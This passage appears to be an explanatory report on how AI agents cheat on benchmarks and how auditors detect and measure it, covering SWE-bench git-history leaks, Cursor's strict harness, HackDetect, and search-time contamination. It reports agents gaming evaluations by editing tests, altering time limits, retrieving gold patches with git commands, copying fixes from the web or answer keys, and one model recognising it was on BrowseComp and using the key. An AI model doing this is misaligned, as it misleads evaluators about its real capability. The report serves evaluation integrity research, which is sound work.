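| CVE-Bench, CAISI's internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

Only the first two rows are leaks, while the other two are grader gaming. Human reviewers confirmed every success behind these figures, so there should be few false alarms. The figures leave out any cheating the reviewers missed, which is why CAISI calls them lower bounds.

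The averages don't show how the models differed. The SWE-bench Verified logs covered 498 tasks and five models. OpenAI's o3 made both successful lookups, a rate of 0.4% for that model, and the other four made none. On Cybench, GPT-5 had three of the four successes and o3 had the fourth. Both were among the most capable models in the set. Inflation of this size would matter only in a close comparison.

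Failed attempts were much more common. Every model that CAISI checked for guessing tried at least once to guess a Cybench string from clues in the task description, and some did so in most of their task attempts. None of the guesses succeeded. Several models edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the grader restores the original tests before scoring.

AISI's rates look far higher than CAISI's because they include attempts. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* give the figures for five models, each with 475 runs:

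| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Differences of one or two points between neighbouring rates could easily be chance, and AISI saw no clear trend with capability. The gap between these rates and CAISI's 0.3% on Cybench does not show that cheating has become more common, because the models are newer, the tasks are different, and an attempt to cheat may not produce a pass.

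### Leaks that the harness supplies

CAISI's reviewers score one trace at a time, but a leak in the harness can look normal in any single trace. For example, an instruction file with detailed advice about a task seems ordinary until an auditor notices that each task's file contains the answer to that task.

Stein and colleagues built the auditing tool Meerkat to find patterns that span many traces. The auditor describes in plain language what counts as a violation. Meerkat groups similar traces into clusters, and an agent then searches the clusters and looks more closely at anything suspicious, so it doesn't have to read every trace in full. Stein and colleagues report finding nearly four times as many examples of cheating on Cybench as earlier audits had, which is a good reason to treat an audit's count as a lower bound.

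Meerkat found three harnesses that gave agents answers. Two were the Pilot and ForgeCode harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The third was on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which compares agents on several benchmarks. It inserted solutions into the prompts for USACO, a benchmark of programming olympiad problems. The agent did nothing to get these solutions, so a reviewer who looked only at its actions would have found nothing wrong. A useful trace therefore has to include the text that the harness gave the model.

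Stein and colleagues estimated how much the leak raised ForgeCode's score by replacing the affected runs with runs from a clean harness. The score fell from 81.8% to about 71.7%. This is fairer than cancelling every affected pass, because tasks the model can solve without the answer still count. But it also removes any legitimate advantage ForgeCode's harness had on those tasks, so its score without the leak might have been somewhat higher than 71.7%. Rerunning ForgeCode with the answers blocked would measure the effect more directly.

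Terminal-Bench's organisers ruled on four cases, and their announcement includes some of the developers' explanations:

| Agent | What the organisers found | Developer's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, from QuantFlow | Setup uploaded each task's tests | An accidental leftover from internal testing | Removed and invited to resubmit |
| OB-1, from OpenBlock, on Terminal-Bench 1.0 | Changed time limits | Did not know that this was cheating | Resubmitted soon afterwards |
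| OB-1, later case | Encrypted solutions inside the agent's program file | A public apology | Removed |
| ForgeCode | Solutions from the internet in its instruction file | None reported | Affected trials scored zero |

A simple search of the files can miss stored answers. OB-1's solutions were encrypted, which made their text look like random data, so searching the program for the text of an answer would have found nothing.

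Under the new rules, a submission must include a trace for every trial that passed, and an agent judge reads all of them. Submitters can challenge the judge's findings. The organisers also run automatic checks for altered settings and ask the public to report cheating that the judge and these checks miss. They plan to publish the judge so that developers can check their entries before submitting them. That should help honest developers find accidental leaks, though a dishonest one could use it to revise a submission until the judge no longer flags it. The rules don't specify who records the trace, and a submitter whose own software records it can leave things out.

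### Connecting a leak to a score

Finding that an agent read an answer is only part of an audit. The auditor also has to connect it to the score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, propose keeping five kinds of material from each run for this purpose. Their tool, HackDetect, works from this "audit bundle":

1. the benchmark's specification: what the task asks for, what the agent may use, what should stay hidden and how scoring works;
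2. the trace;
3. the answer, code or file that the agent submitted;
4. the score record, including the grader's output;
5. if one exists, a comparison score from a run without the leak.

The specification lets an auditor interpret the rest. Reading project files is normal when fixing a bug, but a gold patch in the same folder changes what the test measures.

HackDetect first filters the trace for events that might matter, such as a read from a private folder. A language model then judges one event at a time. It can open files in the bundle, but it can't run commands, use the network or change the score. It has to establish that a shortcut was available, that the agent used it, and that the grader gave credit for the result. The paper calls these three links *expose*, *exploit* and *mislead*. The model must cite the place in the records that supports each link, and a separate check rejects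 citations to events or lines that don't exist.

In one SWE-bench Pro run, the agent could read the corrected code and the hidden tests for a bug in Ansible, a program for managing computers, in its container. It read them, checked that its own files matched the corrected ones exactly and submitted them, and the grader accepted the result. Other runs include only some of these steps. If an agent reads a hidden file but nothing from it reaches the submission, HackDetect does not count the score as misleading. But it counts full marks for an empty submission as misleading, even though the agent exploited nothing.

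These links come close to presence, use and effect, but the third is weaker than effect. It shows that the grader credited work that used the leak, not that the agent would have failed without it. For the effect, Shao and colleagues need the comparison score. They call the difference the *Mislead gap*:

*G* = *S*(exploit) − *S*(intended),

where the first term is the score with the shortcut and the second is the score on the same task without it. In the invented 100-task test from earlier, *G* would be 58% − 50%, or 8 points. The paper's five measured gaps run from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. They are individual cases and say little about benchmarks as a whole. The smallest comes from Frontier Science, a set of research questions. Runs that closely matched the paper behind a question averaged 0.850, and the others averaged 0.403. Runs that found the paper may have differed from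 the rest in other ways too, so some of that gap could have another cause.

Shao and colleagues sort leaks into five types by where they enter the evaluation. Each type calls for a different record, as the right-hand column suggests:

| Type of leak | Example | Where an auditor would look |
|---|---|---|
| Answer source | A public page contains the fix | Network log and trace |
| Hidden state | Hidden tests are readable in the container | File snapshot and system-call log |
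| Generation mechanism | The order of the data gives away the answer | Submitted code, beside the code that generated the data |
| Interaction feedback | Repeated scores reveal the target | Score record for every attempt |
| Evaluation pipeline | The grader accepts an empty file | Submission and grader output |

Even a complete access log would not reveal the third type. The researchers demonstrated this type with a test in which a program had to work out which variables cause which others. The data generator always listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639 without opening any hidden file, compared with 0.018 when it did not use the order.

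HackDetect found evidence of a misleading score in 331 of 494 passing runs on Frontier Science, mostly because agents had found and copied the source paper. On AutoLab, which sets research and engineering tasks, it found such evidence in 24 of 36. The highest rate on any other benchmark was 21.7%, on SWE-bench Verified. Someone had already picked out those traces as suspicious, so the rate doesn't contradict CAISI's 0.1%.

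### False alarms

Shao and colleagues compared HackDetect with human labels on 53 Frontier Science traces. HackDetect flagged 31 runs, and 29 of them had copied from a source, a precision of 0.94. The sample contained 38 such runs, so recall was 0.76. The two wrong flags were among the 12 runs in which the agent had worked out the answer itself, a false-positive rate of 17%. Precision depends on how common copying is in the sample. At the same rates, in 1,000 traces of which only 10 contained a leak, HackDetect would find about 8 of the leaks and raise about 165 false alarms.

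Twelve runs are too few to establish the false-alarm rate, and it must be much lower on other benchmarks, because HackDetect flagged none of the 820 traces across five sets. An auditor should therefore measure precision on the benchmark being audited, with roughly the share of leaks expected in a real audit.

Simple text searches can return nothing but false alarms. Before any scored run on AppSci-Bench, Srivastava and colleagues searched the files available to the agent, the model's calls and the event log for words that might indicate a leak. They set the search to flag too much rather than too little, and it returned 348 hits across seven tasks. People read every hit in context and found no real leaks. The hits came from the phrase "ground truth", which the agents used for test cases they had made up themselves.

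Reading 348 passages is a reasonable amount of work for a check before release. But the result doesn't show how many leaks the search would miss, because there was no known leak to find. Planting a few harmless leaks before the search would give an estimate.

Labels for what an agent did with information can be even less reliable. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (October 2026), Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka tested several rules for turning traces into such labels. They gave agents school arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time. Because the researchers knew each wrong value, they could follow it through the trace and see whether the agent used it.

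Suppose the calculator returns 29 when the right answer is 30, and the agent continues with 30 without comment. One rule correctly records that the error did not spread. Another rule, which looks for a repeated calculation, records that the agent never checked the result. Both rules worked as designed, but a reader of the second label would think the agent had trusted the calculator. Such silent corrections made up 10% to 85% of the cases the researchers could decide, depending on the model.

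The rule for checking did badly against human review. It agreed with the reviewer on 67 of 81 traces, or 83%, which sounds good. But the reviewer found real checking in only 6 of the traces, so a rule that always answered "no" would have agreed on 75. The rule reported checking in 16 traces, and the reviewer confirmed 4. Of the 14 disagreements, 12 were cases where the rule gave credit for checking that had not taken place, for instance when an agent stuck in a loop repeated the same calculation. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, makes the weakness visible:

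κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.827 − 0.758) / (1 − 0.758) ≈ 0.29.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Two annotators who could not see the automatic labels also had a kappa of 0.29 with each other, which suggests that people found the judgement hard too.

Changing a rule can change a finding even when the traces stay the same. For one model, the first version of the rule for spreading errors left 56 of 155 cases undecided, and a revised version left 6. Auditors who report how often agents used a leaked answer should therefore publish the rule they applied and keep the traces so that others can rescore them.

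The researchers devised these rules themselves, and calculator errors differ from leaked answers. But leaks pose the same difficulty, because a model can open an answer file and still solve the task by itself. Models seem to rely more on what they read when they cannot check it. Adeniji and colleagues repeated the experiment with chemistry questions that required looking up the energies of molecules, which the models could not work out for themselves. When the lookup returned a wrong value, the models used it in 681 of 702 cases.

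## How much of a score disappears when a leak is closed?

Evaluators have measured the effect of closing a leak most often with SWE-bench and its successors, where the code's version history contained the answer.

### Fixes in the version history

Git, the program that most software projects use to track changes, saves each change as a *commit*. To make a SWE-bench task, the benchmark's developers copy a project and return its files to the *base commit*, the last version before the bug fix. The later commits remain in the copy, and one of them contains the gold patch. An agent can list every commit with `git log --all`, look for one that mentions the bug and display it with `git show`. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, points out that blocking the internet doesn't help, because the commits are on the test machine.

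Members of the SWE-bench team said on Hacker News, a discussion site, that the code they had written to hide the future commits was not enough. They called it a classic bug, which went unnoticed partly because only recent models seemed to exploit it. The team has since removed the future commits from the official images. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes finding the same bug and switching to the repaired images.

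In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report that SWE-bench Pro and Multi-SWE-bench, which were built in the same way, still had the leak. They work at Poolside, an AI company, and started looking because a model in training had gained 20% on SWE-bench Pro over a weekend. Its new score of about 64% would have put it at the top of the leaderboard.

Removing the commits takes more than deleting the branches, tags and other named pointers that Git uses to find them, because anyone who knows a commit's identifier can still display it. *Code Isn't Memory* (2026) describes a safer procedure, which deletes the pointers, runs Git's clean-up command to erase the orphaned commits, then checks for any that remain and cancels the run if it finds them. The final check matters because a countermeasure can be missing without anyone noticing, as the *Arctic-SWE*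 team discovered through a similar check 240 steps into an earlier training run.

Older commits can give away a fix too. Reading them is a normal part of debugging, and *FrogNano* (2026) calls it the most common source of false alarms when a model checks traces for this leak. But an audit of 386 traces in *Code Isn't Memory* found 5 more leaks in which the agent had opened an old commit that changed a file the gold patch also changes. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first hid only the commits that contained the reference solution. Agents kept exploiting the remaining history, so the researchers deleted all of it.

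How much a model gains from the leak depends heavily on its training. In one training run without the countermeasure, the share of attempts in which *Arctic-SWE*'s model looked past the base commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200, and this added 0.30 to its average reward. *SWE-Master* (2026) blocked the commands that allow this while training its model. Unblocking them slightly lowered the model's score, probably because it had never learned to use them well.

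### How a run-time ablation works

In a run-time ablation, evaluators keep everything in the manifest fixed except one channel. For task *i*, let *a*ᵢ be the share of runs that pass with the channel open, and *b*ᵢ the share that pass with it closed. The estimated effect is the average of the differences *d*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ over all *n* tasks. An approximate 95% interval is

mean(*d*) ± 1.96 × *s* / √*n*,

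where *s* is the standard deviation of the differences. Comparing each task with itself is more precise than comparing two averages, because some tasks are much harder than others and this variation cancels out.

With one run per condition, only the tasks whose result changes affect the estimate. Suppose 20 of 100 tasks change from pass to fail and 10 change from fail to pass. The score drops by 10 points, but the interval runs from about 0 to 21 points. Ten tasks improved even though the agent had less to work with, so results vary a good deal by chance, which probably explains some of the 20 losses too.

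A paired bootstrap also gives an interval. A program draws tasks at random, with repeats, until it has as many as the original test, and computes the average difference for that sample. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to measure the effect of an ordinary, declared input. In this benchmark, agents write tests that expose bugs planted in software libraries. One version of the prompt explains which kinds of properties to test and supplies a template. Removing this help lowered Qwen 3.6 Plus's score by 6.7 points, with an interval from 2.2 to 11.6. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell by 0.2 points, with an interval from −3.4 to 3.7, so the help may have made no difference to that model.

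*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) applied the same design to the history leak. The code that built the images for SWE-bench Multilingual had removed future commits only from Python projects. The researchers kept the harness fixed and ran eight models on the 300 tasks before and after a full clean-up. Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0. No model's score rose, although some would very likely have risen by chance if the clean-up had made no difference.

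### Cursor's study

In June 2026, the AI coding company Cursor published a larger comparison, Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Jain first had a model audit 731 traces of Opus 4.8 Max (Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting) on SWE-bench Pro. The auditor saw the task and the trace but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. In 57% of all traces, the agent found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the version history.

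Some agents had worked out that a fix must exist. In one task from 2019, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in the program jq but couldn't, because the test machine had a newer version that included the fix. The agent inferred that the bug had already been fixed and began searching for the solution.

Cursor then built a stricter harness. It deletes the version history before the agent starts, replaces it with a single commit and restores the original only for scoring. It also blocks the network, except for a list of package registries, the sites from which programs download the libraries they need. The scores on SWE-bench Pro fell sharply:

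| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 |

Composer 2.5 is Cursor's own model, so the company has an interest in the result. Cursor published a larger loss for Composer 2.5 than for any rival, which makes the study more credible. But Jain also recommends tests built from non-public code and names Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, as an example.

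Opus 4.8 originally passed about 637 of 731 tasks (87.1%), and the audit found that it had retrieved the fix in 63% of those passes, or about 401. In the strict harness it passed about 534 tasks (73.0%), a net loss of 103. So it apparently needed the fix for only about 103 of the 401 tasks and could have solved the other 298 without it. Cancelling all 401 passes would have reduced the score to 32%, compared with 73.0% in the strict harness.

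This estimate assumes that every lost pass was a retrieved one and that no failed task became a pass. Neither is likely to be exactly true, since results vary between runs. But we can calculate a minimum without either assumption. The model passed 534 of the 731 tasks in the strict harness. Only 330 of the 731 were not retrieved passes, so at least 204 of the 534 passes must have been on tasks for which the model had earlier retrieved the fix. That is just over half of the 401 retrieved passes.

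The minimum still depends on the auditor's labels, and Jain doesn't report how well these agreed with human judgement. It also depends on the strict harness having closed every leak, but the registries it allows can hold later releases of the project under test that include the fix. A model may also remember a fix from its training, as OpenAI found with SWE-bench Verified, and no change to the test environment can prevent that.

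Daniel Vaughan's *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2's score dropped by 21.48 points on a version of SWE-bench Pro with safeguards against shortcuts such as copying an existing patch. A model may copy a fix that it could have written, likely because copying is easier. The article notes that it takes a few commands and far fewer tokens than exploring, editing and testing.

Jain gives no confidence intervals, but the figures allow a rough one. If each score comes from one run per task, and as many results changed as the scores allow, Opus 4.8 Max lost 14.1 ± 4.5 points, which is too much to be due to chance.

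Closing the leaks also changed the ranking. Cursor compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual. In the strict harness, Composer 2.5 fell from 9th place to last, while Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from 15th to 8th. Opus 4.8 lost 9.1 points at maximum effort and between 3.8 and 5.2 at the three lowest settings. The GPT models lost between 1.1 and 3.8 points. The benchmark has 300 tasks, so those losses amount to 3 to 11 tasks, too few to tell which GPT model relied on the leaks more.

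In mid-June, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index because some models had copied fixes from the version history, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Still, run-time leaks probably explain less than half of the recent progress on this benchmark. By OpenAI's count, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and Opus 4.8 Max still scored 73.0% in the strict harness.

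### Removing only the future commits

Cursor closed two channels at once, so its figures don't show how much each one contributed. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues at Amazon isolated the history leak in *Dissecting Model Behavior Through Agent Trajectories* (2026). They ran SWE-bench Pro with the internet switched off throughout, using the public containers as released in the "base" condition and removing the future commits in the "sanitized" condition, which left the code and earlier history unchanged. Each model attempted all 731 tasks five times.

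They also counted direct leaks, meaning runs that passed after the agent had displayed the exact commit containing the gold patch:

| Model | Base | Sanitized | Loss in points | Direct leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.90% | 56.58% | 3.32 | 5.33% |
| Opus 4.6 | 57.45% | 50.58% | 6.87 | 4.67% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 53.67% | 50.01% | 3.66 | 4.32% |
| Opus 4.5 | 54.58% | 53.70% | 0.88 | 0.65% |
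| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.00% | 54.50% | −0.50 | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 58.57% | 57.45% | 1.12 | 0.00% |

The base scores have 95% intervals of about 1.6 points either way. If the sanitized scores are equally precise, a loss below roughly 2.3 points could be due to chance. Of the six models, only Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost more than that.

The loss in score differs from the rate of direct leaks because the rate measures how often an agent used a leak, while the loss measures how much the leak helped. For Opus 4.6 the loss is larger than the rate, since the count of direct leaks misses other ways to learn the fix, such as a neighbouring commit, a comparison between branches or a commit message that names the file to change. For GPT-5.4 the loss is smaller. It displayed the gold patch and passed in 5.33% of its runs, but would have passed some of those tasks without the patch. The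 difference was far larger in Cursor's study, where Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix and passed on about 55% of all tasks but lost 14.1 points.

Gupta and colleagues also tested four open Qwen models with an extra instruction that required the agent to read a file's history before editing it and to search all commits for the names mentioned in the task.

| Model | Base | Told to read the history | Sanitized |
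|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.75% | 64.51% | 43.39% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 51.40% | 66.81% | 49.68% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 47.44% | 55.51% | 47.68% |
| Qwen3.6 35B-A3B | 46.70% | 48.91% | 45.22% |

The same future commits were present in the first two conditions. Qwen3.5 27B gained nothing from them until the prompt directed it to the commit history. Qwen3-Coder Next found them without being told to look, and its score fell 14.4 points when they were removed. That is about twice the largest inflation given in the paper's summary, 6.9 points. Qwen3-Coder Next's sanitized score is close to the 44.3% its developer published, while its base score is 13 points above that published figure.

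The losses measured from the middle column, such as 17.1 points for Qwen3.6 27B, may not be due entirely to the leak. The sanitized runs seem to have used the ordinary prompt, without the extra instruction, so both the prompt and the history changed. Some of the gain in the middle column may have come from reading old commits, which can help with debugging. A fourth condition, with the extra instruction but no future commits, would separate the two effects.

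### Why two studies disagree about Opus 4.6

On the same benchmark, Opus 4.6 lost 6.87 points in the Amazon study and less than 1 point in Cursor's. The number of closed channels can't explain the difference, because Cursor closed the web as well as the history, which should have made its loss larger.

Chance explains at most part of the difference. If Cursor ran each task once per condition and 15% of the results changed, its estimate would have a margin of error of about 2.8 points either way, and the two results would still be hard to reconcile.

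The prompt is a more likely cause. Gupta and colleagues found that Claude models work better with a numerical target for tool use, such as "make 50+ tool calls". An agent pushed to keep exploring has more chances to open the history. Jain observed more attempts to retrieve answers when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. Neither study varied the prompt for Opus 4.6, so this explanation remains a guess.

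An audit by Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark, also suggests that the setup matters. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that in the sample Datacurve reviewed, Opus 4.6 used the history in about 25% of its passes and GPT-5.4 never did. In the Amazon study, however, GPT-5.4 had the highest rate of direct leaks among the closed models. Datacurve's percentages are uncertain because AI Engineer (2026), a conference's account of a talk on the same work, describes the 25% as attempts, not successful retrievals, and notes that the talk gave no exact denominators.

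Scores without the leak also vary between harnesses. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) hid the history, blocked GitHub and measured 56.7% for Opus 4.6. That is 6 points above the Amazon study's sanitized score and nearly equal to its base score. Some leakage may remain in the CAIS figure, because the original history stays inside the container under an obscure folder name and only GitHub's addresses are blocked. Either way, subtracting 6.87 points from an Opus 4.6 score measured with another harness would be a mistake.

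### A leak without a measurable effect

In PBT-Bench, a program plants the bugs by altering library files when the container starts. An early version of the harness sometimes left backups of these files where the agent could read them. The agent could then find a bug by comparing a backup with the current file.

Jing and colleagues searched the records for commands that read these backups and found them in 383 of 4,800 workspaces (8.0%). Each model had attempted each problem three times under each prompt. After fixing the harness, the researchers reran all three attempts if any of them had read a backup, 672 runs in total. Replacing only the runs that read a backup would have mixed results from the faulty and repaired harnesses within one average. It could also have biased the scores, because an agent may be more likely to search for extra files when it is stuck.

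They then looked for an effect of reading the backups in 160 cases where only some of the three runs had read one. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction, gave *p* = 0.31. If reading the backups had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance in 31% of such comparisons.

The researchers therefore describe the reruns as hygiene, not as a correction for inflated scores. However, the test can't rule out a small effect, and it compares runs in which the agents chose whether to read the file. If they read it mainly when they were struggling, their worse starting position could have cancelled out the benefit. An ablation avoids this problem because the evaluator decides which runs have access.

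### Telling a model not to use the answer

Instructing an agent not to use leaked information takes less work than building a new test environment, but it leaves the leak open. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) tested such an instruction on NYU CTF Bench, a collection of past hacking challenges. They added two sentences to the D-CIPHER agent's prompt, telling it to use no pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the challenge and to rely only on its own reasoning. The agent ran with two models on 180 challenges each, with three attempts per challenge. Its success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, or from 49 to 35 solved out of 360.

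Lee and colleagues attribute much of D-CIPHER's original success to solutions recalled from training, but the result is weak evidence for this. A model can't delete what it has learned, and an instruction to avoid pre-trained knowledge may also discourage it from using the ordinary security knowledge that the test is supposed to measure. The drop is also small for the sample size. If the two sets of results are treated as independent, the drop is 3.9 ± 4.7 points, a range that includes zero.

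The same researchers also did the reverse of an ablation by adding web search to the agent. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 attempts to cheat in the logs. The agent copied the secret string from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published walkthrough in the other 8. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contains all the answers, and printed the one it needed. But hackers also search the web for legitimate reasons, so the 11.5-point gain doesn't show how much cheating raised the score.

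One proposed solution is to run agents in live competitions, whose challenges have no published answers yet. Agents solved 6.3% of the challenges in five such competitions, compared with 14.4% on the old benchmark. Some of that gap may come from a difference in difficulty between the two sets of challenges.

Other tests confirm that instructions don't close a leak. Wang and colleagues ran 26 combinations of agent and model on coding tasks with a prompt that prohibited retrieving the reference solution. The agents retrieved it anyway in 16% of 5,174 runs, and one model did so in up to 40% of its runs. Adams and colleagues found that a similar instruction reduced the behaviour in their model but didn't end it. They still recommend including such an instruction because it establishes what counts as cheating.

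### Limits of the method

Closing one channel can make a leak look harmless if the agent simply uses another. Suppose, in an invented example, that the history and the web both contain the fix:

| | Web open | Web closed |
|---|---|---|
| **History open** | 60% | 59% |
| **History closed** | 58% | 50% |

Closing either channel alone lowers the score by 1 or 2 points, but closing both lowers it by 10. An evaluator who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes the web and the history as two routes to the same fix and warns that disabling only one is not enough. Running all four combinations of open and closed channels shows both the total effect and how far one channel can replace the other.

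In practice there are more than two routes. After Adams and colleagues removed the future commits, their agents looked for the projects on GitHub. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the agents tried web archives, another code-hosting site and package registries, though not all of these attempts succeeded. Wang and colleagues found agents copying the solution from installed packages, including some from the agent's own harness. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists several Git commands that agents used to search the version history for a fix, including searches for commits no longer reachable from any branch. Failed searches use up steps and time, so a score measured with the leaks closed can slightly understate what a model could do if it didn't search.

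Blocking the network creates the opposite problem, because it removes legitimate help along with the answers. Agents use GitHub to install software and read the source code of a project's dependencies. Some of the 14.1 points that Opus 4.8 Max lost may therefore reflect missing documentation rather than missing answers. Running the strict harness on similar tasks whose fixes have never been public would help check this, because any loss there would have to come from something other than leaked fixes.

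Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes a setup with no network access and no history after the date of the bug report. This works because each task needs only the files in its container. Some Terminal-Bench tasks cannot be run without network access. In one, the agent has to download a YouTube video of a computer game and write down the moves it shows. Adams and colleagues cite a run in which GPT-5.4 searched a speedrunning site for the list of moves.

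## What counts as a leak when looking things up is part of the task?

Evaluators can run a bug-fixing test offline, but not a test of a search agent, which uses information from the web to write an answer or report. Switching off the web would remove the ability being tested. As Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) write in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, on the live web "lookup is part of the capability". Evaluators therefore have to distinguish research from leaks when both come through the same permitted tool.

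*Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025), a study from Scale AI, offers a workable dividing line. A page causes *search-time contamination* when it gives clues to the answer because its content comes from the test itself. Suppose a medical exam question describes a patient and asks for the diagnosis. Using a clinical guideline to work out the diagnosis is research, but a flashcard site that reproduces the question with its answer is a leak, even if the same search returned both.

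Before a test, evaluators can check for web pages that contain its questions and answers. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes a web search for each of 513 questions from the knowledge test MMLU. For 13.8% of them, the top five results contained both a large part of the question's wording and the correct answer.

### What blocking Hugging Face changed

Han and colleagues ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-written questions, and on SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science). They logged every source and marked a question as contaminated if any address pointed to a copy of the test on Hugging Face. This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA and 2% to 4% of GPQA. In one log, the agent compared its own result with the answer in the dataset, saw that they differed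 and submitted the dataset's answer.

When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, scores fell by about 15%, but only on the contaminated questions. NIST's background page on cheating reports the drop without that qualification. A 15-point drop on 3.4% of the questions lowers the score on the whole exam by only half a point. Even that could matter on HLE, where leading models were sometimes only a point or two apart.

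When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, Sonar Deep Research did worse on the contaminated GPQA questions. Comparing the agents' scores on contaminated and other questions had missed this effect, because they did no better on the contaminated ones. Those questions may have been harder than the rest, which would have hidden the benefit of the leak.

The leak was still small compared with the value of searching. Sonar Deep Research's HLE score roughly tripled when it could use the web, and blocking Hugging Face removed little of that gain. Restricting the search to pages from before the test's release lowered scores on HLE and SimpleQA, which suggests that later copies and discussions of the questions had helped, although later pages can also contain legitimate information. The leak rates also depend on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a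 Hugging Face link.

### Three levels of leak

A list of suspicious addresses misses copies on other sites, and an address alone doesn't show that the page contained the answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, therefore distinguish three levels:

- *Benchmark metadata leakage*: the search results include an address associated with test material, such as a quiz site or the name of the dataset. A program compares each address with a list of patterns.
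- *Question-context leakage*: a page contains the question's wording, or the passage on which the question is based, without the answer. A program finds the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question and divides its length by the length of the question.
- *Explicit answer leakage*: a page contains both the question and the correct answer. A language model makes this judgement. It has to reject a similar question about a patient of a different age, as well as any guideline from which the agent could deduce the answer.

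Compared with human labels, the model that judges explicit answers found 83% of the leaks in a sample from one test, with no false alarms. On another test, about 95% of its detections were correct.

Most of the results come from Tongyi Deep Research, an agent whose full traces are open to inspection, on six sets of medical questions. The table shows how many questions had each kind of leak (one question can have several), and how the agent scored on all questions and on those without a metadata leak:

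| Test | Metadata | Context | Answer | Score, all questions | Score, no metadata leak | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74% | 14% | 24% | 87.34% | 90.24% | −2.90 |
| MMLU, medical | 30% | 3% | 8% | 94.86% | 94.24% | +0.62 |
| Medbullets | 32% | 4% | 3% | 76.17% | 74.38% | +1.79 |
| MedQA | 32% | 2% | 3% | 91.28% | 92.78% | −1.50 |
| HLE-149 | 48% | 3% | 2% | 24.83% | 20.78% | +4.05 |
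| MedXpertQA | 41% | under 1% | 1% | 40.61% | 37.64% | +2.97 |

Wang and colleagues conclude from HLE-149 that leaks can inflate scores by up to 4%. This evidence is weak because it compares different questions instead of the same questions with and without the leak. The agent saw an explicit answer on only 3 of the 149 questions, so explicit answers can explain at most 2 of the 4 points. Most of the other flagged questions had only a suspicious address. The patterns for flagging addresses include words as general as "test" and "question", so a page about a blood test would presumably match.

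On MedMCQA, where answers leaked most often, the comparison makes the leaks look harmful, probably because the agent ends up on exam sites more often when a question is hard. Another estimate uses the agent's score without web access, which was 72%. With web access, it scored about 95% on the 507 questions with a leaked answer. If it would otherwise have scored 72% on those questions too, the leaks added about 5 points to its overall score.

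A high leak rate can also have almost no effect on scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it hardly needed those pages. Step Deep Research had a leak rate of 9% and scored 93% with search and 92% without.

Valyu, an agent that searches curated sources, had no leaks on those 100 questions. Wang and colleagues then tested it on PubMedQA, whose questions come from abstracts in PubMed, a medical database that Valyu can search. Leaks appeared on 65 of 100 questions (the paper's main text gives 78%). A trusted source that is safe for one test can therefore still contain the answers to another.

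### An agent that worked out which test it was taking

In these studies, agents mostly came across answers while searching for the subject of the question. A more deliberate case occurred on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) summarises Anthropic's March 2026 report of the case. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a question was extremely specific and combined many conditions, as benchmark questions often do. It inferred that it was being tested on BrowseComp, found the answer key and used it.

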